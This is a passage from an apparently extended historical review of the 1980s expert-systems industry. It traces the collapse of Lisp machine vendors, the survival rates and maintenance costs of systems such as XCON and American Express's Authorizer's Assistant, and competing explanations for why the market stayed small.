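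Each system in the book covered one narrow field with handwritten rules, whereas a library covers every field. If a knowledge engineer needed a week to encode the ideas in one book, a million books would take about 20,000 years of work. The prediction about the library therefore depended on programs that could extract ideas from text themselves. Success at American Express or Digital was no evidence that anyone could build such programs.

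The Los Angeles Times also complains that the authors give only one vague paragraph to the workers whose jobs the computers would take. This omission becomes more serious as the promised gains grow. If 100 people become ten times as productive and their company doubles its output, it needs only 20 of them. In practice, many of the savings in the book came from fewer errors or less waste, which need not eliminate any jobs. But a reader who believed the general promise of tenfold productivity would have had good reason to ask what would happen to the displaced workers.

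## What became of the market and the systems after 1988

When *The Rise of the Expert Company* came out, the companies that sold expert system technology were already in trouble, but many of the companies that used the technology were still building more expert systems. The two groups continued to fare differently for years, because a system can keep saving money long after its vendor goes bankrupt.

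### The Lisp machine makers

The hardware makers failed first. The market for Lisp machines was worth $200 million in 1986, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s. Symbolics had 58 percent of it, Lisp Machines Inc. 13 percent, Texas Instruments 12 percent and Xerox 9 percent. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, after raising about $40 million from investors. Xerox moved its AI business into a separate company in 1988 and shut that company a year later. Texas Instruments dropped its Explorer machine in 1991, and Symbolics went bankrupt in January 1993.

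By 1987 nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. The price of a Symbolics machine had fallen from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, so the company had to sell three and a half machines to earn what one used to bring in. Sun's general-purpose workstations could also run Lisp software and cost about half as much. Phillips thinks programmers got far more done on a Symbolics machine, but many customers evidently didn't think the difference was worth the higher price. Symbolics had also signed ten-year leases in 1986 on offices it soon didn't need.

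Some of the earlier demand had come from a reseller. In 1985 Texas Instruments agreed to sell Sperry $42 million worth of Explorers over three years, for Sperry to resell under its own name. Feigenbaum, then on Sperry's board, recalled in a 2018 discussion among industry veterans that Sperry's salespeople were unable or unwilling to switch from selling ordinary computers to selling this kind of machine (transcript published as *AI*, Computer History Museum, 2019). Sperry gave up after about three years.

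### The tool vendors

Paul Harmon, who had compiled the book's appendix, reviewed the American market for software tools in Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an issue of the newsletter he edited. Sales had grown in 1989, but much less than he had expected:

| Kind of tool | Sold in 1988 | Projected for 1989 | Sold in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
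| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | 237 |
| Lisp-based | 900 | 1,100 | 970 |

Part of the shortfall in mid-sized tools came from an error in the 1988 sales figure. Harmon projected sales of 7,000 when he believed that vendors had sold 4,500 in 1988, but he later found that this number included sales in Europe. The growth he expected, about 56 percent, would have raised the corrected 1988 figure to roughly 5,400, but sales actually grew 29 percent.

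Harmon called his method "less than scientific". He asked vendors and users for figures, checked them against his notes and adjusted them until they were more or less consistent. He didn't believe any specific number was correct, and his earlier estimates had usually been a little high.

Harmon was more optimistic about the users. They had bought tools, built a few systems, found that the technology worked and grown steadily more confident for three years. He counted several hundred working medium to large systems and several thousand smaller ones. Many weak vendors had disappeared in 1987 and 1988, and he thought the market was entering 1990 in its best shape for three years. He declared that "the AI winter is over", meaning the slump in interest and money that had followed the boom, and expected 1991 and 1992 to be even better. Harmon edited a newsletter for people who managed and developed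 expert systems, so he had his own reasons to hope for a recovery.

The recovery he predicted for the vendors did not last. He had expected Aion, the leading seller of mainframe tools, to pass $30 million in sales by the end of 1990. Aion later merged with its main rival, AI Corporation, and Platinum Technology, a larger software company, absorbed the merged company, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a former industry analyst's recollections. Advanced Decision Systems, which built custom systems largely for the military, sold itself in 1991 for about $10 million. Brian McCune, one of its founders, said in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) that it would have fetched $20 million two years earlier.

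Feigenbaum's own companies struggled too. In another session, also published as the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), he agreed with a colleague that IntelliCorp had gone through five chief executives. He said that at Teknowledge he had rushed to hire a chief executive and chosen the wrong man, who "wrecked the company". Peter Friedland, one of IntelliCorp's founders, looked that company up during the meeting and was surprised to find it still in business, selling software for customers of the German company SAP.

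### How many systems survived

The best evidence on the systems themselves comes from Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), an article in MIS Quarterly. Gill traced by telephone an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue and gathered detailed information on each. By 1992 companies had abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, but about a third were still thriving.

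Gill's systems date from the early and mid-1980s, the same generation as those in *The Rise of the Expert Company*. A third is therefore a reasonable first guess for the share of the book's systems that survived, though Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii picked successes, which may have lasted longer than most.

If companies dropped the same share of systems every year, that share was about 20 percent, since a third survived after five years. A cheap system could still be an excellent investment. Du Pont's typical program cost $14,000 to build and was claimed to save $100,000 a year, which would repay its cost in less than two months. But if systems needed three years to pay for themselves, companies would have dropped about half of them before they broke even.

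Gill found that most of the abandoned systems were dropped for managerial rather than technical or economic reasons. Users did not accept the system, its developers left, the company handled the move from development to maintenance badly, or the company's priorities changed. Some of these answers presumably came from people who had worked on the systems and preferred to blame management rather than their own program.

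Managerial and technical causes are also hard to separate. Suppose only one knowledge engineer understands how a system's thousand rules affect one another. Losing that engineer is a managerial problem, but it ends the system's use only because the rules are so hard for anyone else to change.

Gill's follow-up, *Expert Systems Usage* (1996), used data on systems from the same period to study the users' side. Research on job design suggests that people like tools that give them more control over a task or make it less routine. Gill found that long-term use was related to such changes in the way this research predicts. A system could therefore give good advice and still fall out of use because it made its users' work duller.

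The market research firm INPUT (1989) found that 43 percent of the applications in its sample were in production, with the others still in development. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* searched published reports and found records of 440 systems in use. Harmon's estimate was in the thousands, so most working systems were never written up. Those that were written up were probably better than average, and the reports don't show how long the systems stayed in use.

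### The later history of the book's cases

The Authorizer's Assistant at American Express lasted longest of the systems whose later history is known. Marilyn Stark, the director in charge of it, told Hernandez (*American Express Authorizer's Assistant*, 2001) that it had run around the clock since the last quarter of 1988 and that the original rulebase was still in production. The company had extended the rules but never had to rewrite them. By 2001 the core program had more than 3,000 rules, and the whole system about 35,000. The system had also moved from a Symbolics machine to an ordinary IBM computer.

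The president of MindBox, which succeeded the vendor that had supplied the tool, also said that only five people maintained the core system, while a comparable conventional system would need 30 or 40. Stark confirmed the system's long life, but the staffing figures come only from MindBox.

The program's role had also grown. In Kingston's 1989 account, it advised a person, who made the decision. *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) reports that by then it settled some charges itself and passed only the rest to authorizers, with a recommendation.

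American Express was satisfied enough to build a second system, the Credit Assistant, which went into use across the United States in December 1991. It helped analysts review accounts that statistical models had flagged as risky. Resolving a case took one computer transaction with the new program, down from an average of 22.

The reduction from 22 to one, which sounds like the kind of gain the book promises, applied to only one part of the job. Analysts still had to read the advice, telephone cardholders and decide what to do. Dr. Dobb's reports that American Express estimated the overall improvement in productivity at 20 percent and the savings at a minimum of $1.4 million a year. Some of the tenfold gains that Feigenbaum reported in 1988 may likewise have applied to a single step.

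The Credit Assistant also lost some of the flexibility that had been a selling point of expert systems. It ran on the company's mainframe, so its developers had to follow the mainframe's release schedule. Dzierzanowski and colleagues list this as a weakness because it made the rules difficult to change quickly.

#### XCON and the cost of changing rules

Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that Digital spent $2.7 million a year, in 1987 dollars, on maintaining XCON. The company was changing about 3,000 rules a year by then, so each change cost roughly $900. Even if the reported saving of $25 million a year did not account for this expense, the net gain would have been about $22 million. Digital could afford such heavy upkeep because XCON saved so much, whereas a system that saved $1 million a year would have lost money with the same maintenance costs.

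A commenter on Software Memories who helped move XCON from research into everyday use at Digital explains why changes were so expensive. Each time the developers added a batch of rules, the program went into an endless loop, and they spent hours finding the cause with poor debugging tools. They eventually made the rules run in a fixed order by giving them a shared counter.

This workaround gave up much of the technology's appeal, because anyone who added a rule to XCON had to think about when it would run, much as an ordinary programmer would, instead of leaving the timing to the inference engine. The comment describes an early version with far fewer rules than XCON had in 1987, and its writer still considers the program quite useful.

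#### Schlumberger's Dipmeter Advisor

The oilfield-services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret measurements of how rock layers tilt around a borehole. Schlumberger's best interpreter, Al Gilbreath, was about to retire, and the company feared that no junior employee would be nearly as good. For a while it charged customers separately for the program's analysis, at 50 cents a foot, or $2,000 for a 4,000-foot borehole.

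Reid Smith, who worked on the program, described its limits to the Computer History Museum. Its rules came from Gilbreath, who knew the American Gulf Coast best. His knowledge carried over to similar geology in the Niger Delta but did not apply in western Canada, where the oil lies in ancient reefs. The largest improvement in performance came from better software underneath the rules, which turned the raw signals into features the rules could use. This somewhat qualifies Feigenbaum's principle that knowledge provides the power, since Gilbreath's rules depended on an accurate description of the rock.

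Smith says that the technology never went away at Schlumberger. The company built it into larger products, where rules work alongside statistical methods.

#### Du Pont, IBM and Fujitsu

The forecasts of rapid growth at Du Pont and IBM look too high given what happened elsewhere. Ed Mahler had expected Du Pont to have 2,000 systems by 1990. In early 1990 Harmon counted only several thousand small systems in use at all American companies, so Du Pont would have needed a large share of them to meet Mahler's forecast. Harmon may have missed many small programs used only in the office where an employee wrote them, so his count doesn't rule out the forecast.

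Few other companies copied Du Pont's method. In 95 percent of INPUT's survey sample, no end users built or modified expert systems. The knowledge engineers were almost always programmers, and INPUT concluded that development by end users was a "fiction".

IBM's Herbert Schorr had expected the number of systems inside the company to double every year. He left about two years after taking charge of a business unit meant to bring AI products to market, and remembered no product announcement before he went. Friedland told the Computer History Museum that Schorr had cancelled IBM's agreement with IntelliCorp "in a fit of pique" in 1988, which Schorr denied. Both were recalling events from thirty years earlier, and either may have misremembered. Harmon's newsletter supports Schorr, since it reported that IBM began selling its own version of IntelliCorp's KEE in 1989, though it added that IBM probably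 made little money from such tools that year.

The same caution applies to Feigenbaum's story about Fujitsu, one of the Japanese companies in the book. He interviewed the president of Fujitsu Laboratories, a Mr Sato, who was an AI enthusiast, and asked what message to take back to Americans about expert systems. Sato replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Feigenbaum dated this conversation to 1987. If he remembered the year correctly, he heard this serious doubt from a sympathetic user while he and his coauthors were still preparing the book, in which Cuff found no failures described.

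### Why the industry stayed small

Analysts had predicted a $4 billion market for expert systems, but according to Gill the actual market was about a tenth of that. In *Tiger in a Cage*, the abstract of a conference lecture, Feigenbaum (1993) admits that he did not understand why. He still believed that expert systems could speed up professional work by factors of ten to several hundred, but companies had adopted them cautiously, and growth had been "linear" when he would have expected it to be exponential. He asked whether the technology had basic flaws that didn't show in the best systems. That question could not be answered from his own book, because it described the best systems.

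The cost of hardware explains the fall of Symbolics and its rivals, but not the fate of the whole industry. Harmon told the Computer History Museum in 2018 that vendors of tools for personal computers and mainframes, whose customers had never needed a Lisp machine, had faded at about the same time.

Feigenbaum and several other founders partly blamed management. Feigenbaum said AI was so obscure in the early 1980s that the companies attracted only second-tier and third-tier executives. Phillips also lists inexperienced managers among the causes, along with confusion over whether the companies were selling products or consulting. The historian Thomas Haigh raised a good objection at the museum's meeting. He said database companies had bad managers too, but demand for databases was so strong that at least one of those companies was bound to become huge, whereas no expert system vendor did.

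Brad Allen of the tool vendor Inference thought the early sales had misled everyone. His company was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began shipping its product. Much of the money came from the government and from research groups that wanted to try the technology. Many of them then decided it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

Selling to the rest of the company was much harder. Feigenbaum described "a giant wall" between the research groups and the MIS departments, whose managers feared losing their jobs if a new program crashed their computers. When he tried to get IntelliCorp's software from Shell's research group into its main business, the information systems manager refused to allow Lisp on the company's machine. Russo had complained in 1989 that the book did not tell champions how to persuade these departments, and evidently Feigenbaum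 had not found a way to do so either.

The vendors' tools also left customers with the harder part of the work, which was extracting the knowledge and keeping it up to date. Doug Lenat, who advised Inference, recalled that customers typically began by switching off the advanced features of its tool because they didn't understand them. Denny Brown of Teknowledge said that his company's projects for clients paid off, including one at Procter & Gamble with an audited return of twice its cost in two years, but that they required people with master's degrees in AI from Stanford. "We were selling reasoning, not answers", Feigenbaum concluded, and by his own principle the knowledge missing from the empty shells was more valuable than the reasoning they provided.

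Software Memories puts more weight on the technology. Rules were hard to debug and maintain, and the programs couldn't learn from large amounts of data. They also depended on the assumption that some expert already knew the necessary rules. The writer, an analyst, had earned a record bonus for helping Teknowledge raise money, and so had more reason than most to favour the industry.

Harmon, who had been optimistic in 1990, gave the bleakest explanation. He now thought the demand had never existed. In his view, a few companies needed expert systems, many needed something simpler, and the idea that every company should run several "hasn't panned out". Lenat and Friedland strongly disagreed. They thought there had been a market but the vendors had failed to reach it.

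Companies kept using rules, however. Feigenbaum remembered a tutorial in the mid-1980s at which employees of the database company Oracle announced, by the afternoon coffee break, that they could put the whole technique inside their product. Some of the old tool vendors later sold their inference engines as software for "business rules", and Harmon had heard that the bank Wells Fargo had 300 people working on such rules. But most of these rules came from manuals and regulations that the companies had already written down. They are easier to collect than a specialist's unwritten know-how, which Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii had urged companies to capture.
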